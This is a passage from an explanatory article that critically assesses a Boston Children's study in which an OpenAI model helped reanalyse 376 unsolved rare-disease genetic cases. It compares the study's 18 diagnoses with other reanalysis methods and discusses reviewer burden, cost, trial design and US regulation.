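The evidence about immune cells is stronger. T cells use this receptor to follow a trail of S1P out of tissues and back into circulation. Fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, makes T cells lose the receptor, which traps them in the lymph nodes. A variant that weakened the receptor might similarly keep T cells in the skin, where they could continue to attack pigment cells.

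Kim and colleagues reported in the Journal of Cell Science in 2003 that S1P reduced pigment production in cultured cells. This finding is harder to fit into the model's explanation. If S1PR1 causes this effect, a more active receptor would reduce pigment, whereas T cells stay in tissue when the receptor is less active. One deletion could both reduce pigment and keep T cells in tissue only if it strengthened some of the receptor's signals and weakened others, or affected pigment cells and T cells differently. Receptors can behave this way, but researchers would have to show that this one does.

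Brownstein said that the model had found a paper from "about 2000" proposing that researchers seriously consider S1PR1 as a cause of vitiligo, and that several other papers added details of the pathway. The model connected this older suggestion with a variant in a particular patient and proposed how the variant might act. Brownstein thinks that she or a motivated colleague could have made the connection with unlimited time, but she said that a person tires by the fourth page of search results, and this search went to page 30.

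She gave the dates from memory, and at least one seems slightly off. She said the scientist who cloned S1PR1 in 1988 works in the building next to hers. She didn't name him, but the description fits Timothy Hla of Boston Children's, who published the gene's discovery with Thomas Maciag in 1990. The laboratory work may well have begun by 1988. The date of the vitiligo paper is harder to check because she didn't give its title or authors. If her date of 2000 is right, the model probably also searched for the gene as EDG1, the name most researchers used then.

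Brownstein's team emailed the scientist, who invited them to meet. In August 2026, Spichak reported that they were studying whether the variant causes vitiligo. Brownstein hopes that a positive result could lead to a new treatment.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the S1PR1 explanation. Vitiligo affects up to about 1% of people, so as many as three or four of the 376 patients might have it by chance. It usually results from a combination of many genes and environmental factors. The patient's variant table also contained at least 1,000 other variants, and a model trained on so much text can probably produce a plausible explanation of how many of them could cause vitiligo. Researchers could test this by giving the model variants picked at random from healthy people, asking how each might cause vitiligo, and checking whether specialists can tell those arguments from the one about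 S1PR1.

A defect in this receptor might also have contributed to the patient's heart and lung problems. Yujing Liu and colleagues reported in 2000 that mice without the receptor die before birth because their blood vessels don't mature properly. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the model made this argument, or whether either parent carries the deletion. If a healthy parent carries it, the deletion is much less likely to explain such a severe heart defect on its own.

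Brownstein said this case is not one of the 18 diagnoses. Reviewers had no basis for classifying the deletion as pathogenic because no link between S1PR1 and vitiligo had been established. Researchers could test for a link by putting the deletion into pigment cells and T cells and measuring what changes, and by looking for other people who have both vitiligo and damaging S1PR1 variants. Brownstein said her team is investigating many more of the model's hypotheses.

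## What the 376 cases yielded and how much the model added

The team diagnosed 18 of the 376 cases. The paper's abstract, which accompanies Najeeb's forum post, gives a 95% interval for each group.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9 to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8 to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1 to 3.6% |
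| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7 to 40.5% |
| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9 to 7.5% |

The 95% interval means that if the team repeated the work on thousands of similar patients, it would probably diagnose between 2.9% and 7.5% of them. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the way the researchers picked these cases from their backlog, which isn't public.

Some news coverage left out the total of 376 cases. Anthony's article for ABC News describes a review of 18 patients' genetic data, which makes it sound as if the model succeeded every time. A moderator of the forum where Najeeb posted made the same complaint about a story in The Independent, writing that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18". But a low success rate is reasonable in cases that specialists have already failed to solve. A more useful question is whether another method would have diagnosed fewer than 18 patients.

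### Why the groups differ

OpenAI says the yields partly reflect how likely each group's conditions were to have a single-gene cause. That probably accounts for the low yield for sudden death. Some of those children died of causes that aren't genetic, and most had few recorded symptoms for the model to match with a disease.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in diagnosis rates between the sudden-death and neurodevelopmental groups, which together had 300 cases and 12 diagnoses. If a diagnosis were equally likely in both groups, each of the 12 would have had a one in three chance of coming from the neurodevelopmental group. The chance of at least 10 coming from that group would be less than one in 1,000.

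The difference in yield between the neurodevelopmental and neuromuscular groups could easily be due to chance. At a 10% yield, the 61 neuromuscular cases would have produced about six diagnoses instead of four.

Early psychosis has the highest yield but the weakest evidence, with two diagnoses among only 15 patients. One more diagnosis would have raised the yield to 20%, and one fewer would have cut it to 6.7%. The result doesn't rule out an underlying rate as low as 2%, which would produce two or more diagnoses in about one of every 28 groups this size, or as high as 40%, which would produce two or fewer in about one of every 37. One of the two diagnoses was also very likely the 22q11.2 deletion, which a standard test for missing DNA could have found.

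The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of patients. The sudden-death group accounted for more than half the cases but only two of the diagnoses. Without it, the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%, which is a fairer comparison with studies of living patients. But that figure, like the others in the table, includes some diagnoses that another clinic had already made.

### The seven rediscoveries

Those earlier diagnoses are the rediscoveries. The public accounts don't describe any of them individually, but one could arise when a family enrolls in the research program and later visits another hospital, where a laboratory finds the responsible variant. The other hospital would tell the family, but if nobody updated the research record in Boston, the case would still look unsolved to the research team years later.

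In the abstract, the researchers list these seven rediscoveries as a secondary output, so a reader could reasonably add them to the 18 diagnoses and get 25. OpenAI and NBC News count them among the 18.

OpenAI's count is almost certainly right. Its employees helped write the paper, and its statement is explicit. The abstract also calls the 18 "new local diagnoses", an odd phrase unless some had already been made elsewhere. The full paper, which isn't free to read, should settle the matter.

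That leaves 11 patients with no earlier diagnosis elsewhere, or 2.9% of the 376. The 95% interval, calculated like the others, is about 1.5 to 5.2%. OpenAI doesn't say which groups the seven came from. If all of them were neurodevelopmental cases, that group had only three new diagnoses among 100 patients.

In a rediscovery, another clinic had presumably already confirmed the variant and told the family, so the family may have learned nothing new. Correcting the record is still worthwhile because the team can stop searching and include the patient in research on the right disease, although the team might have learned of the diagnosis by phoning the family.

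Rediscoveries are more valuable as a test of the model. The patient records available to the model and the research team did not include the outside diagnosis, which other people had reached independently. Rediscoveries therefore avoid some of the problems with the solved cases the team used to develop the prompt.

However, these seven are only the cases where the model succeeded. To know how often it missed such diagnoses, the team would have to ask all 376 families whether another clinic had found an answer. Seven would be an excellent result if there were eight such diagnoses in total, but a disappointing one if there were 20. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check.

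The outside diagnosis could also have reached the model indirectly. According to OpenAI, public databases already listed the variants in "several cases" as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. As with the solved cases, the ClinVar column in the patient's table could have revealed the answer. OpenAI doesn't say how many such cases there were or how many were rediscoveries.

A simple filter can find a variant that ClinVar lists as pathogenic, without a language model. Deciding whether the variant explains the illness is harder. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-year-old boy with muscle weakness who carries a pathogenic frameshift in the muscle gene RYR1. He inherited it from his healthy father, and this type of damage generally causes only recessive disease, so the variant doesn't explain his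 illness. Conventional software can also apply this inheritance rule, so it might have found some of the Boston diagnoses.

### The separate figure of "more than 40"

Three weeks before the paper came out, OpenAI said in a customer story about Boston Children's that the hospital's "co-pilot geneticist", which combines genetic data, symptoms and medical literature, had helped diagnose more than 40 previously unresolved rare conditions.

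That figure covers the hospital's wider work with AI. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the hospital tried, what counted as a diagnosis, or whether the 40 include the study's 18. They probably do, because the descriptions of the two systems are so similar. If so, adding the numbers together would count some patients twice. Without the number of cases tried, nobody can calculate a yield for the 40 to compare with the study's 4.8%.

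According to the same story, AI saved the hospital about 60,000 hours of work. Those savings came from more than 50 automations that support the hospital's operations, such as handling invoices, so they aren't evidence that the model saved geneticists any time.

### What reanalysis finds without a language model

Nobody tested how many diagnoses analysts without the model, or conventional software, would have produced from the same 376 cases. The best available substitute for a comparison group is other research on reanalysis, most of which did not use language models.

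The closest match is probably Talos, a free program that automatically rechecks unsolved cases. It applies strict rules about a variant's rarity, effect and inheritance, and uses current information about disease genes and variants. In a 2025 preprint, its developers reported 248 diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people, or 5.2%. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 29% of the diagnoses, and new evidence about particular variants for another 23%. The remaining 48% came from better filtering and analysis.

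Exomiser is older and more widely used. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review, groups it with other programs that use a patient's symptoms to help narrow down the possible causes. Like SimulConsult, it returns a ranked list. In Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, reanalysis with Exomiser led to diagnoses for 463 of 24,015 undiagnosed patients, about 2%.

Solve-RD, the European project of Laurie and colleagues, put more expert work into each case. Its systematic reanalysis diagnosed 506 of 6,004 families (8.4%), and separate reviews by individual experts diagnosed another 249. *Comprehensive reanalysis for CNVs in ES data from unsolved rare disease cases* (Demidov, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2024) describes another part of the project, which looked only for missing or extra stretches of DNA and diagnosed 51 of 5,757 families.

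*Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes*, a smaller study comparable to Boston's neurodevelopmental group, covers 553 patients whose data researchers had already analyzed in 2020. A second analysis found the cause in 33 of them (6%). Only eight of these diagnoses depended on new entries in the standard catalog of disease genes. In the other 25, the first analysis had missed the variant during data processing. Boston's 10% is higher, but its interval of 4.9 to 17.6% includes 6%.

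Two further studies report higher yields because they included more relatives, which makes them less comparable. *Diagnostic utility of exome sequencing followed by research reanalysis* reports seven more diagnoses among 65 patients with brain malformations, after many parents agreed to join the analysis. *Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases* reports a likely contributory variant in 27 of 74 families, after researchers added sequence data from more relatives.

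| Reanalysis | Language model | Unsolved cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, 100,000 Genomes Project | No | 24,015 | 463 | 2% |
| Boston, without rediscoveries | Yes | 376 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Boston, all diagnoses | Yes | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |
| Talos | No | 4,735 | 248 | 5.2% |
| *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* | No | 553 | 33 | 6% |
| Solve-RD, systematic part | No | 6,004 families | 506 | 8.4% |
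| *Diagnostic utility of exome sequencing followed by research reanalysis* | No | 65 | 7 | 11% |
| *Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases* | No | 74 families | 27 | 36% |

Boston's yield is typical for this kind of work. OpenAI says that similar studies of heavily reviewed cases report single-digit percentage gains, and the table broadly supports this. Nothing in the table suggests that the language model found more diagnoses than other methods do.

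### Why the yields are hard to compare

Reanalysis can have a high yield because nobody had looked at the cases for a long time. According to *Missed diagnoses*, the standard catalog gains roughly 250 links between genes and diseases each year. An analyst who returns to a case after 10 years therefore has about 2,500 new links to consider, compared with 250 after one year. The same article cites yields of 10 to 23% from two large commercial laboratories that reanalyzed their own exome data. It attributes most diagnoses from reanalysis in clinical practice to newly discovered links.

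The date of each Boston patient's last full review isn't public, which makes it harder to judge how much the model added. Repeated earlier analysis would make new diagnoses harder to find, but Beggs said at OpenAI's event that his team had last looked at many of the cases years ago. If most of the 18 diagnoses came from cases that nobody had opened for 10 years, almost any competent reanalysis would have found some of them.

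The yield also depends on what counts as a diagnosis. In the brain malformation study, laboratory rules classified the variants of two of the seven diagnosed patients as of "uncertain significance", but the medical team judged that the variants caused or contributed to the disease. Boston's stricter definition would exclude those two patients and lower the yield from 11% to 8%. The study of 74 families used an even looser definition. Its 36% refers to variants that "likely" contributed, and including candidate genes that researchers had seen in only one family raises the figure to 51%.

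Some projects also collected new data, such as the parents' DNA, which most of the Boston packets already included. A genome study of 744 families, led by the Broad Institute as part of the US research consortium GREGoR, had a 29% yield. That figure is even less comparable with Boston's because those families had new genomes as well as old exomes, and many had not been through repeated reanalysis.

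The Manton Center has also diagnosed a larger share of families when it spent far more effort on each one. In the pilot by Brownstein and colleagues, specialists met every week for a year to discuss six unsolved families, and could use long-read sequencing, RNA sequencing and other tests. They diagnosed three of the six. The researchers warn against treating this 50% as an estimate of general yield, because the group was so small and they had selected families likely to have a single-gene disease.

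The language model could easily have missed two of those three diagnoses. One patient had a deletion of 119,000 bases in TTN, a type of variant that the model's tables covered poorly. Another had an insertion in RNU4-2, the gene altered in ReNU syndrome. This gene makes no protein, so a table made from exome data would not have included the insertion.

### Other work with language models

Most other research on language models in rare disease uses patients who already have a diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, for example, tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 90 patients whom doctors at Vanderbilt had diagnosed between 2016 and 2024. The models received a clinical summary and suggested diseases. Such a test can measure how often a model finds a known diagnosis, but not how many unsolved cases it would help solve.

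*Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that does a narrower job than the Boston model. It gathers published evidence for rare-disease analysts, automating the reading that takes Brownstein hours per variant, but people still decide what the evidence means.

*RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Its system first uses conventional methods to pick about 44 candidate genes per patient. A small language model then examines four types of evidence separately: symptoms, ClinVar records, computer predictions of damage, and RNA data, which can show whether a gene is working normally. The system combines the results into a ranking.

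The researchers tested it on 119 solved cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for patients whose illnesses other doctors could not identify. They also ran other methods on the same patients, a kind of comparison the Boston study lacked.

| Method | Correct gene ranked first | Correct gene in the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RareCollab | 62% | 94% |
| RareCollab without earlier records of the variant | 39% | 79% |
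| Claude Sonnet 4.6, using symptoms and gene names | 33% | 79% |
| Same small model as RareCollab, given all the evidence at once | 14% | 49% |

The same small model did far better when the researchers divided the evidence into separate tasks than when they supplied it all at once. Boston's approach was closer to supplying it all at once, since a single model received the whole packet. But o3 Deep Research was a much stronger model and could search the web, so this probably hurt its performance less.

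The second row is more relevant to the rediscoveries. When Qi and colleagues removed earlier records about the variants, such as ClinVar entries, the share of correct first choices fell from 62% to 39%. A system with access to such records has a large advantage when somebody has already classified the responsible variant. This is a good reason to report results separately for variants with and without a ClinVar entry, though it doesn't prove that o3 depended on ClinVar.

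Exomiser's results were 20 to 27 percentage points below RareCollab's, so without a language model it ranked the correct gene in its top 10 in roughly 70% of cases. At that rate, it would have done the same for about 13 of the 18 Boston diagnoses. The true number could well be lower, because earlier analysts may already have used similar software and solved the cases that suited it best.

Qi and colleagues also ran RareCollab on 500 unsolved cases. On average, each had two variants with strong support from at least three types of evidence, but the paper doesn't report that any of these roughly 1,000 variants led to a confirmed diagnosis. The solved cases also had about two variants with this much support, so finding two in an unsolved case is only weak evidence that either explains the patient's disease. The Boston team went considerably further, taking its candidates through laboratory confirmation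 and back to families.

### How much the model probably added

A diagnosis in this study could come from new knowledge, a second look at old data, or something the model did that other methods would not have. The published total combines all three. Updated software should find most of the cases Brownstein called "plain as day", in which the variant was already known to be pathogenic and only the gene's link to the disease was new.

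Other cases are harder to credit to a routine update. Exomiser ranks only variants that appear in its input, so it could not have found the chromosome 22 deletion in a table that didn't list it. Software that detects deletions might have found it in the original sequence data, but that would have been a different analysis. A program that scores one gene at a time would also be poorly suited to the TTN and SRPK3 case. But that case may not be among the 18, so these examples show what the model can do, but not how often that ability matters.

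Running conventional software on the same packets would show more directly how much the model added. Suppose the software had found 13 of the 18 diagnoses, plus two that the model missed. The model would then have found five diagnoses that the software missed, or 1.3% of the 376 cases, and the best procedure would be to use both. If the software had found only three of the 18, the case for the model would be much stronger.

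The team could have run such a test. Exomiser is freely available, and the Manton Center used Multiscore in its pilot with six families. Multiscore, an AI-assisted program from the testing company GeneDx, ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms. Shringarpure couldn't recall tests of any other language model and said only that the team had used the best one available at the time.

The model may have helped mainly by saving labor rather than by adding diagnoses. Beggs said that it makes his team's work "much faster and much more efficient". A tool that makes reanalysis practical for hospitals that would otherwise never get around to it could help many patients, even if it finds nothing that a thorough expert would have missed. Whether it does so depends on how much work it leaves for the experts.

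### False leads, time and cost

The researchers did not measure that work. OpenAI lists time saved, cost, clinicians' effort and the burden of false positives (candidates that turn out to be wrong) among the things they did not measure.

Beggs said that a report usually contains two to six possibilities, so the 376 cases would have produced roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates. The experts would have had 42 to 125 candidates for each of the 18 diagnoses, or 68 to 205 for each of the 11 new ones.

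These figures overstate the burden in some ways. Reviewers used the model's confidence scores to focus on the most promising candidates, and they could probably dismiss many others quickly. Some unconfirmed candidates may also be correct but lack enough evidence for a diagnosis.

Talos appears to produce fewer candidates. Its developers report that it returned about one variant per case on average when they had data from both parents. At that rate, its 4,735 cases would have produced about 19 candidates per diagnosis. But Talos doesn't supply a written argument with citations, so each candidate may take an analyst longer to investigate.

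Anthony reported that, according to the researchers, the model helped specialists sift through each case in about six to 10 minutes. This is probably how long the model took to run, since it is within the range OpenAI gave for a deep research report. All 376 cases would then have needed 38 to 63 hours of running time, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. The team could have finished sooner by running several cases at once.

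The next table shows how that human time could vary, assuming two reviewers checked every candidate. The minutes per candidate are invented.

| Time per candidate for each reviewer | Two candidates per case | Six candidates per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 125 hours | 376 hours |
| 15 minutes | 376 hours | 1,128 hours |
| 30 minutes | 752 hours | 2,256 hours |

At Solve-RD's pace of 42.8 minutes per patient, experts would need about 268 hours for 376 cases. The Boston workflow would take less time than that if reviewers needed only five minutes for each of two candidates, but about four times as long if they needed 15 minutes for each of six. Even the slower review could be an improvement on Brownstein's manual search. The public evidence doesn't show which scenario is closer to what happened.

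The cost per diagnosis is just as uncertain. It would include preparing the packets, running the model, reviewing the candidates, confirming variants in a laboratory and counseling families. The model may be a small part of the total, since specialists' time is expensive.

Hospitals could instead spend the money on full genome sequencing for patients who have only had exome sequencing. Beggs said a full genome now costs less than $1,000. It's unclear how many of the 376 patients might have benefited from this, because the number who already had a genome isn't public.

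Anthony notes that the study also did not measure whether the diagnoses changed patients' care. Any such benefit would probably go mostly to the 11 patients with new diagnoses, because the other seven had already been diagnosed elsewhere. It would be smaller if either of the two sudden-death diagnoses was among the 11, because a diagnosis after a child's death comes too late to change that child's treatment. It can still help the parents understand what happened and learn whether other children are at risk.

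## From the study to a tool for other hospitals and patients

The Manton Center is turning the study's workflow into an assistant that other clinical teams could use. At OpenAI's event, Brownstein said the assistant was for anyone who knows how to analyze a genome but has no time to start over after a negative result. The team was still building it in August 2026, according to the most recent public accounts. Spichak reported that month that they were working with OpenAI to give other researchers and clinicians access.

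### The assistant and its funding

The money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and is separate from the NextGenAI grant that Brownstein held in 2025. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists the center as one of six organizations sharing $9.5 million. The Foundation doesn't give the individual amounts, which may differ widely from an equal split of about $1.6 million each.

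The Foundation calls the assistant low-cost and "platform-agnostic", meaning a hospital could run it on models from different companies. A tool built only for the study's model would have stopped working when OpenAI withdrew that model from its developer service in July. A hospital could also choose an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, without sending patient data to an AI company.

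Changing models takes some work because the Boston team wrote its prompt around the mistakes it saw o3 Deep Research make, and another model may make different ones. The 123 solved cases from the study would be a convenient test for each replacement.

### How a new paper could reopen an old case

Shringarpure wants a system that reanalyzes a case whenever a relevant paper appears and emails a researcher if it finds something convincing. Beggs expects AI agents to do this regularly in the background. The team hasn't published a design, but Beggs's figures give an idea of how such a system could work.

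Suppose a paper links gene E to a muscle disease. Software could record the gene, inheritance pattern and symptoms, then search every stored variant table for gene E. Each filtered table covers 500 to 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 human genes. If every gene were equally likely to appear, 50 to 100 of the center's 2,000 unsolved families (2.5 to 5%) would have a variant in gene E. The software could drop the families whose symptoms or inheritance pattern don't fit, and the language model would write a full report on the rest for an expert to review.

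Searching first saves a lot of computing. The standard catalog gains about 250 links between genes and diseases a year, so running the model on all 2,000 families for each new link would take 500,000 runs a year. Running it only on families with a variant in the newly linked gene would take 12,500 to 25,000, even before the software narrows the list by symptoms and inheritance.

Newly discovered disease genes, reclassified variants and new symptoms can all change a result, so any of them should trigger a reanalysis. The system would have to monitor ClinVar and the patient's record as well as the journals.

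Repeated analysis also gives the model more chances to be wrong. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing a new explanation that is convincing but false. After 10 runs, the chance of at least one such explanation is 1 - 0.9^10, or 65%. Reviewers would waste time rechecking the same false explanations unless the assistant kept a list of rejected candidates and why each was rejected. OpenAI recommends versioned prompts and audit logs, which would help reviewers tell whether a new answer came from a new paper or from a change in the software.

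### What a hospital would still need

OpenAI says access to a model does not replace sequencing infrastructure, confirmatory testing, genetic counseling or specialist judgment. Another reanalysis program at Boston Children's, which doesn't use a language model to find diagnoses, provides good evidence of how much work these involve. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's pilot, which ran from July 2024 to May 2025. A neural network scored each patient's variants using 43 features, such as rarity and fit with the symptoms, and staff reviewed the variants with high scores.

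| Stage | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Software reanalyzed the data | 2,144 |
| Software flagged at least one variant | 253 |
| A bioinformatician found a variant worth pursuing | 53 |
| A second reviewer agreed, and the team told a clinician | 42 |
| The clinician strongly suspected that the variant caused the disease | 33 |
| The patient had received a pathogenic or likely pathogenic result | 1 |

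The early stages were quick. Reviewers spent an average of five minutes on each of 310 variants in the first review and three minutes on each of 57 in the second, then 20 minutes on each patient's report. That comes to about 43 hours of staff time for 2,144 patients.

The later stages were much slower. When Rockowitz and colleagues wrote their paper, one of the 33 patients had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic result, five had results of uncertain significance that were still likely to help their care, and 15 cases were in progress. The team did not pursue confirmation for the other 12. Researchers already knew about the variant in five of those cases, the hospital had lost touch with five patients, and two others had died.

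Because of staff turnover, the hospital had to find a different clinician for 24 of the 42 patients. Claritas Genomics, the laboratory that had sequenced 22 of the patients, closed in 2017, so those patients needed new samples for confirmation and couldn't get free reanalysis. The hospital set aside money for patients whose insurers wouldn't pay.

A language model might find diagnoses that this neural network misses, but it would do little about the delays that follow, which depend on people, laboratories and insurers.

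Many hospitals would also have trouble getting the data. In the United States, raw sequence data usually stays with the commercial laboratory that did the test. Boston Children's arranged to get its data back from one such company, GeneDx, and by May 2025 had received files for 6,279 patients and 10,825 relatives. The hospital also has software that extracts new HPO terms from patients' notes every month. Rockowitz and colleagues warn that a system like theirs may cost too much for hospitals without their own genomics experts, and a cheap assistant would remove only part of that cost.

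More candidates also mean more appointments. Australian staff interviewed for *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* worried that reanalysis would lengthen already long waiting lists, and noted that some patients would need a new referral. Consent can be a problem too, since a family may have joined a research program many years earlier. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, which deals with Hungary and EU law, argues that broad consent to research should not automatically authorize a clinic to evaluate or communicate every later AI finding.

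The case for automation is still strong because the current system reaches few patients. At Boston Children's, only 15% of patients whose notes mentioned plans for reanalysis had received it. Clinicians had requested it for 9% of white, non-Hispanic patients and 5% of patients from other groups. A program that checks everyone doesn't depend on a patient or doctor remembering to ask. The hospital plans to run its existing pipeline twice a year for most patients, and more often for groups such as newborns in intensive care.

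### Newer models and work elsewhere

No other hospital appears to have published a repeat of the Boston study, and nobody has reported running the 376 cases through a newer model. Current models are much stronger than o3, so a repeat could well find more diagnoses. Variants missing from the tables would still be harder to find, although o3 inferred the unlisted deletion on chromosome 22.

OpenAI mentions GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, as a possible successor but says the study didn't test it. At launch, GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, barely ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 73.2%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since updated the model, and its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports gains mainly in drug discovery and genomics. Yunyun Wang of OpenAI told R&D World that the company tracks the model's performance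 in medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, laboratory assistance, and industry workflows. A good genomics score may be promising, but it doesn't measure how many unsolved cases a model would help diagnose. OpenAI also limits access to GPT-Rosalind to eligible research organizations, so many clinics couldn't use it.

The most informative recent test covers a narrower job, classifying genetic variants. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinGeX, an agent that combines the language model DeepSeek-V4 with 105 small procedures for tasks such as searching a database or applying a classification rule. On 79 variants from ClinVar, ClinGeX matched the reference classification 89.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for OpenAI's deep research. The researchers chose cases released after the competing models' knowledge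 cutoff and checked the run records for leaked answers.

The result suggests that a general model with web search is unreliable at classifying variants, a step the Boston team left to people. It doesn't show that ClinGeX would have solved more of the 376 cases, because ClinGeX started with a known variant, whereas the Boston model had to pick one out of thousands.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the agent helped professionals interpret rare-disease cases. Fifteen participants each assessed three cases without AI, three with the ordinary DeepSeek chatbot and three with ClinGeX. They reached a substantially correct conclusion in 13 of 45 assessments without AI, 14 with DeepSeek and 26 with ClinGeX. The chatbot made almost no difference, even for people with three to ten years of experience.

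Another team tested two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi 2, on 68 simulated cases, according to the abstract of a talk at SoCal Linux Expo (2026). The researchers made each case by inserting a harmful variant into a patient's otherwise negative data. Their system had 94% sensitivity in prioritizing the variants and matched the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases. This test was much easier than the one in Boston because every case had an answer in the table.

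Earlier in the process, the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to scan health records for children who may need a referral to a rare-disease specialist. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 diagnoses. It could find patients for a program like Boston's, but it doesn't analyze their DNA.

### The proposed trial

OpenAI says that future studies should involve several centers and be prospective, meaning that researchers set the plan first and then follow patients. The studies would compare reanalysis assisted by a language model with standard practice on six outcomes. The second column of the table gives one possible way to measure each outcome.

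| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield | Confirmed diagnoses per 100 patients |
| Time to a candidate | Hours from opening a case to proposing the variant that experts later confirm |
| Clinician effort | Hours spent preparing data and reviewing reports |
| False-positive burden | Rejected candidates per diagnosis |
| Cost | Total spending per diagnosis, including laboratory tests and counseling |
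| Effects on care | Changes in treatment or monitoring within a year |

OpenAI gives no start date, list of hospitals or funding source for such a trial. Spichak reports that Boston Children's plans to study most of the same outcomes.

A trial would need several centers because diagnoses are rare. Suppose the assisted method diagnoses 5% of patients and the alternative 3%. If researchers assigned each patient to one method, they would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 3,000 is more than the Manton Center's whole backlog.

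Researchers could use fewer patients by running both methods on every case and having reviewers judge the candidates without knowing which method proposed them. This would work well for measuring yield and false positives, but less well for measuring effects on care, because each patient would receive the findings of both methods.

The result would also depend heavily on what "standard practice" means. At many hospitals, nobody reopens a case unless a doctor asks, and almost any systematic program would do better than that. A harder test would compare the language model with an automated program such as Talos or the hospital's own neural network.

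A shared set of test cases would help too. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is investing up to $98.5 million over four and a half years in a program called RAPID, which will build a large rare-disease data set and run competitions to benchmark AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services have pledged computing credits and other support.

### Patients who start the search themselves

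Samuel Finlayson and Heidi Rehm argue in *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*, the editorial that accompanied the study, that some patients will have their genetic data reanalyzed without waiting for a hospital tool. Rehm is a geneticist who helped write the 2015 guideline for classifying variants. They expect patient-led reanalysis to become increasingly common because patients have a legal right to their genetic data and anyone can use a consumer AI model. They want the profession to prepare with frameworks for privacy, data sharing and accredited clinical interpretation.

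These safeguards address different risks. A genome uploaded to a chatbot reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it. If a patient finds a variant but never reports it, laboratories can't use that case to classify the variant in other people. And without an accredited service to check the result, a family could act on a false diagnosis.

A summary of the editorial by NSGC, the US professional society for genetic counselors, says that the AI found the Boston diagnoses "with minimal expert input". This is misleading, because experts prepared the data, revised the prompt and reviewed the candidates.

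OpenAI says the study is not evidence that patients, clinicians or customers should use its models to diagnose disease. Ashley Alexander, the company's head of health, sounded more optimistic when speaking to NBC News. Alexander didn't want to "overhype" the result, but also didn't want people to miss "what's possible with even just the version of ChatGPT that's in their pocket today". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because ChatGPT can explain a test report without diagnosing anyone. But the parent of an undiagnosed child could easily take Alexander's remark as encouragement to seek a diagnosis from ChatGPT.

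A parent who tried would be at a disadvantage compared with the Boston team. The laboratory's file might contain hundreds of thousands of variants or more, with nobody to filter them, and it might not include data from the parents. The parent would also lack the team's tested prompt. Even if the results were as good as the study's, about 19 out of 20 patients would get no confirmed diagnosis, though many would get a report full of plausible suggestions.

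Patients do have some advantages. They know much more about their symptoms than a list of codes can convey, they can use a newer model than o3, and they can repeat the search every month. Many are also more motivated than anyone else to keep looking.

Doctors will have to respond to what these patients find. In slides posted by the National Academies, the geneticist Nephi Walton argues that clinicians need the same technology as their patients, or they will miss diagnoses and lose patients' confidence. The US government is also paying two of the RAPID teams, led by the companies FDNA and Probably Genetic, to develop tools that patients can use directly.

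### US rules for a finding made with AI

No single US law covers a patient who brings a doctor a genetic finding from a chatbot. Several existing laws apply at different points.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires the clinical laboratories it covers to give patients their test reports and the full variant information behind them on request, usually within 30 days. Patients whose DNA was read only in a research laboratory may not have this right. HIPAA generally stops protecting the data once a patient uploads it to a consumer chatbot. Protection then depends on the company's terms, consumer law and state privacy laws.

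The Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. A 2016 law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but not software for patients. This may be one reason OpenAI explicitly says that the study doesn't describe an "intended customer use" of its products.

Under the CLIA rules, a laboratory needs certification to report results for use in a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so a doctor who found a chatbot's suggestion plausible would normally ask a certified laboratory to check it. The cheapest option may be the laboratory that did the original test. Rockowitz and colleagues report that GeneDx would reanalyze a patient's data once at no charge, and the clinician could name the variant to look for. A patient who had already used that reanalysis would need a separate test and possibly the insurer's approval.

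According to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, no law explicitly requires doctors or laboratories to routinely reinterpret old genetic results, and courts have not held anyone liable for failing to do so. The article discusses Williams v. Quest/Athena, a lawsuit over a child who died after a laboratory misclassified a variant that it later called pathogenic. The court ruled for the laboratory because the evidence didn't establish that the misclassification caused the death. A patient with a specific, well-supported variant might have a stronger claim against a doctor who ignores it, but that is largely untested.

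State rules are changing quickly. NSGC's digest describes laws passed in 2026 that require human oversight of important clinical and insurance decisions involving AI.

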